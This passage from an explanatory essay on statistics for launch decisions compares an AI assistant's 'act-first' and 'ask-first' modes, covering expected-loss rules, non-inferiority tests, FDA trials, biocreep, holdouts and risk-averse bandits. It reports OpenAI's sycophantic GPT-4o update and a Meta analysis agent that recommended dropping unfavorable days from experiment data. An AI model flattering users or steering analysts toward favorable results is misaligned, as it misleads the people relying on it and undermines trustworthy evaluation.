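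A rule that blocks a launch only when harm is significant ignores both the margin and the expected loss.

### Absence of evidence

Medical researchers have long made the same mistake. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial that compared the drug octreotide with injections into the vein for patients bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, so they had only a 5% chance of detecting the difference they cared about if it was real. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points. The act-first test has about the same chance of detecting a doubling of severe failures.

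Altman and Bland also cite a review of 71 trials with non-significant results from a leading medical journal. Only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments. Halsey (2025) reminds biologists in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that an ordinary p-value can only be evidence against the hypothesis of no effect, never for it. Supporting a claim of safety therefore requires a different calculation.

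### Meta's expected-loss rule

Some launches, such as moving code to a new system, are not meant to improve anything users can see, and the team only wants to confirm that nothing has broken. *Neutral Is Not Free* (Alcain, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, reports that most experimentation platforms approve such a change if the confidence interval for its effect contains zero. This rule allows larger measured drops when the data are noisier. A 1.9% drop in a metric passes if the standard error is 1%, while a 0.2% drop fails if the standard error is 0.1%.

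Their alternative is expected Bayesian loss (EBL), the average harm to expect from launching, with any improvement counted as zero harm. Let m be the measured effect, with positive values meaning improvement, and s its standard error. If the true effect follows a bell curve centered on m with standard deviation s, then

EBL = chance of harm × average harm if there is any = s·φ(m/s) − m·Φ(−m/s)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the share of the curve below that point.

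When the measured effect is exactly zero, EBL is about 0.4 times the standard error. With a standard error of 1%, there is a 50% chance of harm, and that harm would average 0.80%, so EBL is about 0.40%. With a standard error of 0.1%, EBL is about 0.04%. Both confidence intervals contain zero, so the two tests get the same result under the old rule. Alcain and colleagues would block a launch with an EBL above 1% and send one with an EBL between 0.3% and 1% to human reviewers. The more precise test would therefore lead to a launch, and the noisier one to a review.

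They checked the rule against 17 past experiments, of which an expert committee had launched 14 and blocked three. The 1% threshold reproduced all 17 decisions, but they had chosen it to fit those decisions. When they judged each experiment with a threshold set from the other 16, the rule matched all 14 launches and two of the three blocks. A simpler rule, which blocks a launch if the chance of harm is above 80%, did equally well, because the 17 experiments had similar standard errors. This is thin evidence, and it shows only that the rule agrees with the committee, since nobody knows which of the 17 changes did harm.

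For act-first, the same formula can be applied to extra severe failures at $20,000 each:

| Failures, ask-first and act-first | Sessions per arm | 95% interval for extra failures per million | Significant harm? | Shown to be below 5 per million? | EBL per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 200,000 | −14 to +34 | No | No | $0.23 |
| 3 and 3 | 200,000 | −24 to +24 | No | No | $0.10 |
| 300 and 300 | 20 million | −2.4 to +2.4 | No | Yes | $0.01 |

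None of these tests shows significant harm, but their expected losses differ by a factor of more than 20. EBL is deliberately one-sided. With three failures in each arm, act-first is as likely to have reduced failures as to have increased them, so a risk-neutral company would expect no change on average. The $0.10 is in effect a penalty for uncertainty, which the company can reduce by running a larger test.

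The formula understates the risk when the worst losses are missing from the data. If neither arm has a severe failure, the estimated standard error is zero and so is the EBL. Alcain and colleagues warn that EBL is more sensitive to heavy tails than the simple chance of harm is, and recommend calibrating it to the distribution of past effects. In the earlier example, where one in 100 severe failures costs $1,901,000, a typical test showed a gain of $0.09 a session with a standard error of $0.02. Its EBL is practically zero, although act-first actually loses $0.10 a session. Alcain and colleagues expect catastrophic errors to breach the threshold easily, but an error can do so only if it occurs during the test.

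### Spotify's non-inferiority tests

A non-inferiority test requires evidence that any worsening caused by a change is below a margin. Alcain and colleagues consider it the most rigorous of the conventional alternatives, but say teams often abandon it for the confidence-interval rule because the margins are usually so small that the test needs a very large sample.

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) explains how Spotify uses these tests. Like the rule described earlier, Spotify's rule requires a significant gain on at least one success metric and non-inferiority on every guardrail. It also requires that no metric be significantly worse and that the experiment pass validity checks, such as whether the arms have the planned sizes.

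The rule can let a harmful change ship or hold back a good one. A guardrail that has truly worsened by the full margin passes at most 5% of the time. Adding guardrails does not raise this risk, because a change has to pass all of them, but it makes good changes harder to ship. If ten independent guardrails each have 80% power, a harmless change has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of passing them all. With G guardrails, Schultzberg and colleagues divide the acceptable chance of missing a good change by G + 1. For 80% power overall with ten guardrails, each test then needs a power of 1 − 0.2/11, or about 98%, which takes roughly 2.3 times as many users as 80% power per test.

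Some metrics are tested without a margin. In an example in the paper, podcast listening is a guardrail with a non-inferiority test, while the share of users who experience a crash passes unless it increases significantly. A company could easily treat severe failures the same way as crashes, and two failures against four would then pass. With a margin of five per million, the same result would fail. But most tests of this size would also fail even if act-first were as safe as ask-first, because confirming non-inferiority would take about 4.9 million sessions per arm.

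### Heart-risk trials for diabetes drugs

In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reversed the burden of proof for type 2 diabetes drugs. Developers had concentrated on showing that the drugs lowered blood sugar, but evidence of heart risk had emerged, according to an FDA background document (2018). In pooled trials of muraglitazar, 35 of 2,374 patients died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 9 of 1,351 in the comparison groups. An analysis of 42 trials suggested that another drug, rosiglitazone, raised the risk of heart attack by 43%.

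The FDA's new guidance, *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), recommended that companies show that a drug did not raise heart risk unacceptably, even if nothing had suggested a problem. The test used the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio, which is the rate of heart events on the drug divided by the rate in the control group.

| Upper end of the interval | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or higher | The company needs more safety data before applying for approval |
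| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | The FDA can approve the drug but will generally require another trial afterward |
| Below 1.3 | The company generally needs no further heart trial |

Under the guidance, the estimated risk ratio itself also had to be reassuring, and 1.5 would not be, even with an upper limit below 1.8.

If a drug has no effect on heart risk, the number of heart events a trial needs for a 90% chance of ruling out a risk ratio of R is about

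4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln R)²

This gives 122 events for a ratio of 1.8 and 611 for a ratio of 1.3. The pre-approval trial of semaglutide was designed to rule out a ratio of 1.8 and required at least 122 events. It enrolled 3,297 patients and followed them for a median of 2.1 years. A trial of another drug, saxagliptin, enrolled 16,492 patients.

The trials were expensive. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Diabetes drug delays stir controversy* reported that Eli Lilly's head of diabetes drug development thought the guidance might double development costs. The guidance also affected companies that had already applied for approval. The FDA indicated it might not approve Takeda's alogliptin because the application, filed before the guidance was final, had too little heart data.

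By October 2018, companies had completed eight trials under the guidance. None showed excess heart risk, and some showed that the drug reduced it. An FDA advisory panel then voted 10 to 9 to keep requiring evidence for every new drug, according to AJMC's *Narrow vote calls for keeping drug safety trials but many see changes*. The panel also advised basing post-approval trials on signs of risk found during development. The agency nevertheless withdrew the guidance in 2020. Its draft replacement, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), recommends at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure in late-stage trials and at least 1,200 patients who are over 65 or have heart or kidney disease. Drug companies still complained that the new minimums were unnecessarily large, according to Pink Sheet's *Diabetes Drugs*.

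Eight trials without a harmful drug could mean that the rule was unnecessary or that companies dropped risky drugs before testing them at this scale, and the trials can't show which. They did produce valuable information about benefits, and the FDA later approved two of the drugs, Jardiance and Victoza, to reduce the risk of cardiovascular death, according to RAPS's *FDA revamps safety testing for new type 2 diabetes*. The rule also did not stop development, since the agency approved 13 new non-insulin products in the decade after issuing it.

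Heart attacks and strokes are common enough among older people with diabetes that researchers can count them in a trial of a few thousand patients. At ten severe failures per million sessions, an AI company would need about 12 million sessions to record 122 failures.

### The April 2025 GPT-4o update

The sycophantic GPT-4o update described earlier is an unusually well-documented case of a company trusting good test results over its experts' doubts. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, according to OpenAI, but together they probably weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

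In OpenAI's review, automated evaluations of ability and behavior generally looked good. Safety evaluations mainly covered direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what the company called "vibe checks". Some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly identified sycophancy. Finally, a small A/B test compared ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage.

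To hold back the update, OpenAI would have had to overrule the other results based only on the testers' impressions. It later called the launch the wrong decision.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI begins the rollout |
| Friday, April 25 | The rollout is complete |
| Sunday, April 27 | The problem is clear, and OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce it |
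| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI begins restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Friday, May 2 | OpenAI publishes a detailed account |

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. People often like being agreed with, so sycophancy can raise the ratings the test used to measure quality. Adding users would only have made the misleading result more precise. OpenAI concluded that the test lacked the right signals.

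OpenAI then committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also added evaluations for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some models before release. Giving testers more weight should catch more failures that the metrics miss, but it will also delay some good updates. OpenAI did not report how often testers had felt uneasy about a model that turned out to be fine, so it is hard to judge how much weight their doubts deserved.

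The failure was sycophancy in conversation, not an autonomous action, and it was common enough to surface within days. The case shows how a company can take good metrics as reassurance about something those metrics do not measure, but it is not evidence of how often tests miss severe failures.

### Rewards for noisy tests

Teams often have a personal stake in the result of a test. Soumalias, Mudd and Zaidi (2026), in *Incentive Alignment in Online Experimentation*, study companies that reward teams for the measured gains of the features they launch. A useless feature still has a 2.5% chance of a significant gain, and when it does, luck has made the gain look large. At the 0.05 threshold, the expected credit for testing a feature with no effect is

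s × φ(1.96) ≈ 0.058 × s

where s is the standard error of the test. With a standard error of 1%, the team can expect a credit of 0.058%. If it divides the same users among four useless features, each test has a standard error of 2%, and the total expected credit is 0.47%, eight times as much.

Soumalias and colleagues prove that for any fixed significance threshold and number of users, a team in the worst case does best for itself by running tests worth nothing to the company. In their simulations, a company that rewarded measured gains lost 7% of the achievable value when teams knew how good their ideas were, and 42% when they did not.

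Blocking a launch only when a test finds significant harm also gives teams that want to launch a reason to keep their tests small. Suppose a change slows a page by 1.4%. A test with a standard error of 0.5% would detect the slowdown 80% of the time. With a quarter of the users, the standard error would be 1%, and the test would miss the slowdown about 71% of the time.

One remedy is to use part of the sample to decide whether to launch and the rest to calculate the team's reward, so that the team gets no credit for luck in the first part. In the simulations, reserving 20% of users for calculating the reward reduced the losses to 1% and 12%. With act-first's giant losses, a fifth of the sample would contain no giant loss about 99% of the time and would usually show a gain. The average reward would therefore be correct only if the team paid an enormous penalty whenever a giant loss did appear,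 which no employee could afford.

Amazon tried another remedy, shrinking estimates toward the average effect of past ideas, with more shrinkage for noisier tests. If true effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1% and a test has a standard error of 2%, a measured gain of 5% counts as only 1%. *Rewarding Noise* (Kessler, 2026) compares tests on one part of Amazon's site before and after the change in 2024. The number of tests fell by about 15%, standard errors fell by more than 30%, and launches fell by more than half. Kessler estimates that the value of testing nevertheless rose by about 60%. Amazon changed its launch criteria at the same time, so the new scoring may not explain all of these results. However, another part of the site that kept the old scoring showed no similar improvement in precision.

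AI tools may make it easier to find a favorable result. Meta built an agent to help employees analyze experiments, and *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) reports that in some sessions the agent recommended dropping readings from unfavorable days. Meta now audits sessions for such requests and recommendations. In the act-first test, if two of the four failures happened on the same day, removing that day would leave two failures in each arm.

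### When proof of safety is too much to ask

The main objection to demanding proof of safety is that it would block almost every launch, because any change might conceivably cause some rare disaster and no ordinary test can rule them all out. Delay also does harm. If act-first were as safe as ask-first, every million sessions of delay would waste $100,000 worth of users' time. Altman and Bland give a more serious example from medicine. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack, mostly of streptokinase, found a significant benefit. Combined, the 24 trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths, but the lack of significance in most individual trials had long delayed recognition of the treatment's value.

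The objection is convincing for most software changes, but the right standard depends on the stakes. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that, in studies of whether AI helps people cause serious harm, missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend at least 95% power, which requires about two thirds more participants than 80%, and tests that can show an effect is within set limits. Altman and Bland similarly argue that looking for further evidence matters more when the possible harm is more serious and more people are exposed.

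A company can also act on expected loss without proof either way. Suppose that before the test, the act-first company knows that ask-first causes ten severe failures per million sessions and thinks act-first is equally likely to cause ten or 20. Its expected net effect is then exactly zero. These are the possible conclusions after 200,000 act-first sessions:

| Severe failures under act-first | Probability that the true rate is 20 per million | Expected net effect per session |
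|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | +$0.06 |
| 3 | 52% | $0.00 |
| 4 | 68% | −$0.04 |

With one failure, the company would ship act-first even though the test is far too small to prove it safe, and with four it would keep ask-first even though the test found no significant harm. The decision depends heavily on the initial 50% and the $20,000 cost per failure, neither of which comes from the test. But the company has good reason to take the higher rate seriously, because act-first removes a step that sometimes stops severe failures. It could reasonably ship a new button color after an ordinary test, because it would have no similar reason to suspect harm.

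## Undetected harm that accumulates over many launches

Once a company ships a change, the changed product becomes the control version in its next test. Any harm from the change is then present in both arms, so it cancels when the company subtracts one average from the other.

*Trustworthy online experiments* (2024), a summary of a standard textbook, points out that most successful changes bring small gains. A product therefore usually improves through many launches. Suppose the company moves from ask-first to act-first in 50 small launches, and each adds 0.2 severe failures per million sessions. Together they add 10 severe failures per million sessions.

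| Launch | Failures per million, control | Failures per million, treatment | Increase in that test | Increase since ask-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10.0 | 10.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 25th | 14.8 | 15.0 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| 50th | 19.8 | 20.0 | 0.2 | 10.0 |

Detecting the first step with 80% power would take

7.84 × 0.0000202 / 0.0000002² ≈ 4 billion sessions per arm

and the last step would take almost 8 billion. Comparing the final version with the original takes only 2.35 million, as calculated earlier, because the difference is 50 times as large.

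Measuring each launch perfectly would not necessarily solve the problem. Act-first stops being worthwhile at five extra failures per million, so the company might choose that as its non-inferiority margin. Each of the 50 launches adds far fewer failures than that, but together they reach the margin by the 25th. To cap the total, the company has to measure the margin from a fixed starting point, and the same applies to a limit on expected Bayesian loss.

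### Biocreep in medicine

Medical researchers call this kind of drift biocreep. When an effective treatment exists, it is usually unethical to give patients a placebo, so researchers test a new drug against the current one in a non-inferiority trial. If each new drug becomes the standard for the next trial, a series of slightly worse drugs could end with one that does nothing.

Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated how often a series of drug trials would lead to the approval of an ineffective drug. They ran 1,000 series for each combination of assumptions. Each series began with a trial of an effective drug against a placebo, followed by ten trials of new drugs against the current standard. A new drug was approved only if its trial showed that it kept at least half of the standard's benefit.

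| How well the drugs work from trial to trial | Series in which an ineffective drug won approval |
|---|---|
| Each drug's effect stays the same | 0% to 6.0% |
| The share of patients who respond varies at random | 0% to 13.3% |
| The share who respond falls steadily from 95% to 45% | 0% to 16.3% |

The highest figures come from small trials and pessimistic assumptions about new drugs. Larger trials helped less when the share of responsive patients was falling. In that case, having five times as many patients with the outcome under study reduced the 16.3% figure only to 10.2%.

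The quality of new candidates also mattered. In one setting with falling response, no series led to approval of an ineffective drug when candidates were drawn around a fixed level of benefit, but 23% did when candidates were drawn around a point slightly below the current standard. The second case is the closest match to the 50 launches, each slightly worse than the version before.

The simulated trials also had a safeguard that most product tests lack. Each new drug's benefit over a placebo was estimated by adding its measured difference from the standard drug to the standard drug's estimated benefit. This works well if the standard drug is still as effective as it was in the earlier trials. A company that compares each version only with the previous one keeps no such running total, so drift could happen more easily in software than in these simulations.

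*A victim of its own progress*, on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins at least partly on the original placebo trials. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* addresses a case even closer to act-first, in which researchers shorten a course of treatment in steps and each shorter course becomes the control for the next. Testing all the durations in one trial avoids the drift. A company could similarly test several levels of autonomy at once, with ask-first as one arm.

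### Retrying until a version passes

When a version fails a guardrail, the team often revises it and tests it again. This is sensible if the revision fixes the problem, but if the guardrail is noisy, a version can pass by luck. Alcain and colleagues call this the "safe" winner's curse. In the ordinary winner's curse, a company is more likely to launch a feature when the test has overestimated its benefit. *Overcoming the winner's curse* (Kessler, 2024) describes this effect at Amazon.

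Suppose a team will ship act-first as soon as a test with 200,000 sessions per arm records no more severe failures for act-first than for ask-first. As calculated earlier, each test has a 27% chance of passing. If the team makes only cosmetic revisions and tests each one on new sessions, it has a 79% chance of getting a pass within five attempts. In the test that passes, act-first will on average appear to cause about five fewer failures per million sessions than ask-first, although it causes ten more.

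A stricter rule makes this less likely but does not prevent it. If a non-inferiority test wrongly passes a harmful change 5% of the time, the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is 40%.

One correction is to shrink estimates, as Amazon does. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tried a version that shrinks estimates toward zero but leaves very large ones almost unchanged. They tested it on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. On average, the shrunken estimates were 21% closer to the repeat results than the original estimates were.

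Shrinking the estimate toward zero would turn "five fewer" severe failures into roughly "no change", which is still wrong. Mudd and colleagues also note that if a team tests the same change repeatedly and uses only the tests that pass, the analysis has to account for that selection. The simplest remedy is to pool all the attempts, including the failed ones. If the five versions are essentially the same, the company has a million sessions per arm, and the chance that act-first shows no more failures than ask-first falls to about 4%.

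### Changes that are harmful only together

In the example of 50 launches, the harm is additive, meaning that each launch adds the same amount whatever else has shipped. In an interaction, the effect of one change depends on another:

interaction = rate with both − rate with A only − rate with B only + rate with neither

Etsy's *Understanding the collective impact of experiments* gives an invented example. One team turns the navigation bar orange to make it more noticeable, and another team does the same to the cart icon. Either change might help on its own, but together they make the cart hard to find.

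An assistant could have a much more serious interaction between wider permissions and longer unattended runs. Suppose that in ten sessions per million, it tries to delete a live database. With narrow permissions, the system refuses. With short runs, the user is still watching and stops it. These are the total rates of severe failures per million sessions:

| | Short runs | Long unattended runs |
|---|---|---|
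| Narrow permissions | 10 | 10 |
| Wide permissions | 10 | 20 |

If two teams test these changes at the same time on separate users, neither will find any real increase. Both changes ship, and the rate doubles. If wider permissions ship first, unattended runs will then raise the rate by ten, which a test with 2.35 million sessions per arm could detect. The company might blame unattended runs alone, although narrowing the permissions would prevent the same failures.

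Harmful combinations of changes do get past testing, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o update, whose parts looked beneficial separately. How often this happens is unclear. Spotify's *Cumulative holdback evaluation* describes two features whose combined gain might be 1.5% instead of the expected 4%, but this, like Etsy's orange cart, is only an illustration.

### Holdouts and reverse experiments

A holdout is a group of users a company keeps on an old version so it can judge many launches together. Etsy excludes a small share of traffic, 8% in its example, from all experiments for a quarter. It then gives half of that group everything it launched during the quarter and compares the two halves for several weeks. At Facebook, most product teams on the core app have held back 1% to 5% of users for six months at a time, according to Statsig's *Don’t be a Holdout holdout*.

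Holdout results can differ greatly from those of individual tests. GrowthBook, which sells testing software, reports that the gains from Airbnb's separate tests added up to twice the gain measured in a holdout, and still to 1.3 times that gain after a correction for selection bias.

Microsoft also uses holdouts, and it frequently runs reverse experiments, in which the treatment group loses a shipped feature. For act-first, a reverse experiment would work well for the interaction between wide permissions and unattended runs, because removing either one would cut severe failures from 20 to 10 per million. It would work badly for the 50 small launches, because undoing one of them would remove only 0.2 severe failures per million.

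The holdout has to last long enough to cover most of the drift. If the 50 launches take two years and the company starts a new holdout each quarter, each holdout covers about six launches, which together add 1.2 failures per million. Detecting that increase takes more than 100 million sessions per arm. Each new holdout also starts with the earlier launches already in place, so the comparison leaves out the harm they added.

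Even a two-year holdout needs a lot of traffic. At 200,000 sessions a week, an 8% holdout split in half would take more than five years to collect 2.35 million sessions per arm. Comparing the whole holdout with everyone else would take about a year and a half. A larger holdout would take less time, but Datadog notes that it leaves fewer users for other tests.

If the holdout shows a doubling, the company still has to find out which launches caused it. It could switch off half of them for a random group of users. Distinguishing 20 failures per million from 15 would take about 11 million sessions per arm, and each further split would take more.

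### What a holdout can no longer compare

People in a holdout miss two years of improvements, and the company has to maintain two products. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms therefore typically reserve dedicated long-term holdouts for their most important changes. Small launches like the 50 in the example would rarely qualify.

Old versions also deteriorate. *The Case Against Bandit Testing* warns that code in a switched-off branch eventually stops working, and that errors affecting a small share of traffic tend to go unnoticed. If the holdout fails because it has been neglected, the newer version will look safer than it is.

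Etsy allows exceptions to its holdout for changes that have to reach everyone. A security fix is an obvious case, since withholding it would expose the holdout users to a known danger. Withholding it would also bias the result, because extra failures in the unpatched group would hide harm from the other launches. If both groups get the fix, the comparison is fair, but it no longer measures the fix's own effect.

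Contamination occurs when holdout users encounter the new version, perhaps because a colleague's assistant works in the same shared folder. If one holdout session in ten runs the new version, the measured increase in severe failures falls from ten to nine per million. That makes little difference when testing for harm but can matter more when trying to show that a version is safe. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants in a medical trial switch arms, the chance of wrongly declaring a treatment non-inferior can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

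Holdouts are also harder to maintain for AI products because providers retire models. Once the model behind the original ask-first version is retired, the company cannot keep anyone on that version. It could move the holdout group to the new model but keep the old permissions and approval rules. This would measure the effect of the rules, but the comparison would miss any harm from the model itself because both groups would be using it.

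*SQR* (2018), a paper on expanding tests to more users, says that most long-term holdouts end without anyone learning anything. It recommends them only when the objective is clear. Counting severe failures is a clear objective, but the company has to plan the count in advance and record failures equally well in both groups.

### When the errors cancel

Most launches probably have no effect on severe failures, and some reduce them. If each of the 50 launches were equally likely to add or remove 0.2 failures per million, the total would typically move by only 0.2 × √50, or about 1.4, in either direction. For sustained upward drift, the average true effect among the launches that ship has to be above zero:

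expected total increase = number of launches × average true increase per launch

This can happen even if most launches are neutral and the company's ideas are, on average, harmless. Suppose its teams have 100 ideas:

| Type of idea | Ideas | Shipped | Effect of each on failures per million | Total effect of those shipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to severe failures | 80 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Removes a safeguard | 10 | 7 | +2.5 | +17.5 |
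| Adds a safeguard | 10 | 3 | −2.5 | −7.5 |
| All | 100 | 50 | | +10 |

The effects don't cancel, as they would if the company shipped all 100 ideas, because it favors ideas that save time. Removing a safeguard usually saves time, and adding one often adds time. The tests would rarely detect either effect, because detecting a change of 2.5 failures per million would take about 28 million sessions per arm.

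The numbers of launches shipped are invented, and real companies may do better. They often add safeguards after an incident without waiting for an A/B test, as Railway did when it extended its 48-hour deletion delay to its API. One safeguard that halves severe failures would cancel the harm from all 50 launches. Anthropic's data on replacing approval prompts with an automated check also suggest that some launches that increase autonomy may reduce harm.

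No one seems to have published an estimate of how launches affect severe failures on average. Sigerson and colleagues explicitly leave the combined effect of many changes out of their review. A company without enough traffic for a holdout can at least keep a list of the safeguards it has removed and added. In the example, the list would include seven removals and three additions, which would be a reason to look more closely at the seven removals.

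## Bandit algorithms that avoid risk

An A/B test usually keeps its groups the same size until someone decides which version to ship. A bandit algorithm instead sends more users to the version that looks better while the test is still running. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine, because the algorithm resembles a gambler choosing among machines with unknown payouts.

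A bandit algorithm has to try each version often enough to judge it without wasting many sessions on a bad one. One common method, UCB (upper confidence bound), picks the version whose confidence interval has the highest upper end. Another, Thompson sampling, gives each version a share of sessions equal to the current probability that it is the best.

Researchers judge these algorithms by their regret, the reward lost by not using the best version from the start. If version i earns Δᵢ less per session than the best one and receives Tᵢ of the first n sessions, then

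regret = Δ₁T₁ + Δ₂T₂ + …

An algorithm that never learns has regret proportional to n. A good algorithm's regret grows only as √n or log n, so its average regret per session approaches zero.

With all costs included, act-first has a regret of $0.10 a session. If the company logs only time saved, ask-first has a regret of $0.10 a session instead, and a good algorithm will use act-first nearly all the time.

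### How an ordinary bandit moves users to act-first

Suppose a Thompson sampling algorithm counts only time saved and has given each version 20,000 sessions. The standard error of the difference in the value of time saved is $0.05. If the estimate equals the true difference of $0.10, the probability that act-first saves more time is 98%, so the algorithm now assigns it 98% of sessions. There is a 55% chance that neither version has had a severe failure yet.

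Recording severe failures at full cost helps only some of the time. One $20,000 loss in 20,000 sessions lowers a version's average by $1. If the only failure so far occurred under act-first, which has a 27% chance, the algorithm abandons act-first. If it occurred under ask-first, which has a 12% chance, the algorithm abandons ask-first. Ask-first then gets almost no sessions that could correct its average of about −$1.00. Act-first's average eventually settles at −$0.30, so the algorithm never returns to ask-first, whose true value is −$0.20. (This assumes the algorithm expects session values to have a standard deviation of $5, which is true only of time saved.)

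Bandits do better than A/B tests when harm is common. If act-first also broke code in one of every ten sessions, costing $5 each time, the algorithm would cut act-first's share of sessions to about 4% after 1,000 sessions of each version, while an A/B test would keep it at half.

### Mean-variance bandits

Risk-averse bandits change what the algorithm tries to achieve. Sani, Lazaric and Munos (2013), in *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits*, give the example of a medical treatment that works best on average but has bad side effects for some patients. They score each arm by

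mean-variance = σ² − ρμ

where μ is the arm's average reward, σ² is its variance and ρ is the decision-maker's tolerance for risk. Lower scores are better. If ρ is zero, only the variance matters, and if ρ is very large, only the average does. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Estimate each arm's mean-variance from its rewards so far.
2. Subtract (5 + ρ) × √( log(1/δ) / 2T ), where T is the number of times the algorithm has used the arm and δ sets the confidence level.
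3. Use the arm with the lowest result and record the reward.

The subtraction favors arms that have been tried less often. Regret, the difference in mean-variance between the algorithm and the best arm, falls toward zero roughly as (log n)²/n, except when two arms have the same mean-variance but different averages. For example, if ρ is zero and one arm always gives a reward of 0 while the other always gives 1, neither arm has any variance, but the algorithm keeps alternating between them, which produces a variance of ¼.

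The true variance per session is about 8,000 squared dollars for act-first and about 4,000 for ask-first, so ask-first has the better mean-variance score. But if no severe failure has occurred, both sample variances are about 25, and act-first has the better score whenever ρ is above zero.

The guarantee also requires rewards between 0 and 1, so to scale them the company has to know the largest possible loss. If that loss is $20,000, ρ is zero and δ is 0.05, the amount subtracted in step 2 is larger than the difference between the two variances until each version has had more than 300 billion sessions. Until then, the algorithm would split sessions almost evenly.

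### CVaR at the worst 1%

Variance counts unusually good outcomes as risk too. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) looks only at the bad ones. For the worst 1% of sessions, Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019), in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, define it in a form equivalent to

CVaR = v + E[(X − v)₊] / 0.01

where X is the loss in a session, v is the loss that only 1% of sessions exceed, and (X − v)₊ is the amount above v, or zero if there is none. Severe failures occur in far fewer than 1% of sessions, so if the company counts only those losses, v is zero and CVaR is exactly 100 times the average loss.

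| Sessions counted | Ask-first | Act-first | Difference | Standard error of the difference in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $0.20 | $0.40 | $0.20 | $0.24 |
| Costliest 1% | $20 | $40 | $20 | $24 |

The difference looks much more alarming at $20, but it is still based on four expected failures against two. A risk measure changes how much weight the tail gets without adding information about it, so the standard error has grown by the same factor as the difference and the evidence is no stronger.

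The extra weight can still change the decision. Prashanth and colleagues describe a bandit algorithm that tries each remaining arm equally often, drops the one with the highest CVaR, and repeats until one is left. With two versions, this is an A/B test that uses CVaR as its metric. With 200,000 sessions per arm and ties broken at random, it would choose ask-first about 79% of the time. But it would choose ask-first just as often if act-first saved $0.30 a session and were the better product on average.

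If one failure in 100 costs $1,901,000 and the rest cost $1,000, a typical test would include none of the $1,901,000 failures and would estimate CVaR at about $1 for ask-first and $2 for act-first, instead of $20 and $40. Computing CVaR over a smaller, costlier share of sessions does not help. The costliest 0.001% of sessions, or ten in a million, are all severe failures under either version, so if each failure costs $20,000, CVaR is the same $20,000 for both.

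Estimating CVaR for a smaller fraction also takes more data. For losses with a finite variance, Prashanth and colleagues show that the chance of an error larger than ε is at most

8 × exp(−c × n × f² × ε²)

where f is the fraction of sessions counted and c depends on the distribution. By this bound, moving from the worst 10% to the worst 1% takes 100 times as many sessions for the same accuracy.

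Their estimator for heavy-tailed losses discards very large losses that occur early. In session i, it discards any loss above √( u × i / log(1/δ) ), where u is an assumed upper limit on the average squared loss. If u is 8,000, which is about the true figure for act-first, and δ is 0.05, it would discard a $20,000 loss in any of the first 150,000 sessions. In an arm of 200,000 sessions, that would remove about three of the four expected failures.

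More recent algorithms have stronger guarantees, but mostly for rewards with thinner tails. Baudry, Gautron and colleagues (2020) give the first CVaR algorithms proved asymptotically optimal in *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits*, meaning that no algorithm can have much lower regret over a long enough run. They assume rewards with known limits, and they tested the method in a farming simulation. *Preference-centric Bandits* (2025) extends regret bounds for CVaR from bounded rewards to sub-Gaussian ones, whose tails are at least as thin as those of a bell curve. *Asymptotic Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Risk-Averse Bandits with Sub-Gaussian Rewards* (2026) also assumes sub-Gaussian rewards.

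The company therefore needs a limit on severity that does not come from the test. It may benefit more from building such a limit into the product. If backups kept every loss below $1,000, ten extra failures per million sessions would cost less than $0.01 a session. Act-first would then be better than ask-first by more than $0.09 a session, and the company would not need a risk-averse algorithm to choose between them.

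### Conservative bandits

A conservative bandit limits how much the company can lose by experimenting. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that can't afford to fall more than 10% below its usual revenue at any point. If μ₀ is the average reward of the existing version and α is the tolerated shortfall, the algorithm tracks a budget:

budget after t sessions = total expected reward so far − (1 − α) × μ₀ × t

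The budget must never become negative. In each session, the algorithm

1. calculates a confidence interval for the average reward of each version;
2. picks the version with the highest upper limit, as UCB does;
3. uses the lower limits to check whether choosing that version could make the budget negative;
4. uses that version if the budget is safe, and otherwise uses the existing version, which adds αμ₀ to the budget.

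With probability 1 − δ, the algorithm keeps the budget from going negative at every point, and its regret is at most of the order of

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀)

where K is the number of alternatives and L grows only logarithmically with n. The first term is the regret of ordinary UCB. The second is the cost of caution, which becomes small by comparison in a long run. Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm only in simulations.

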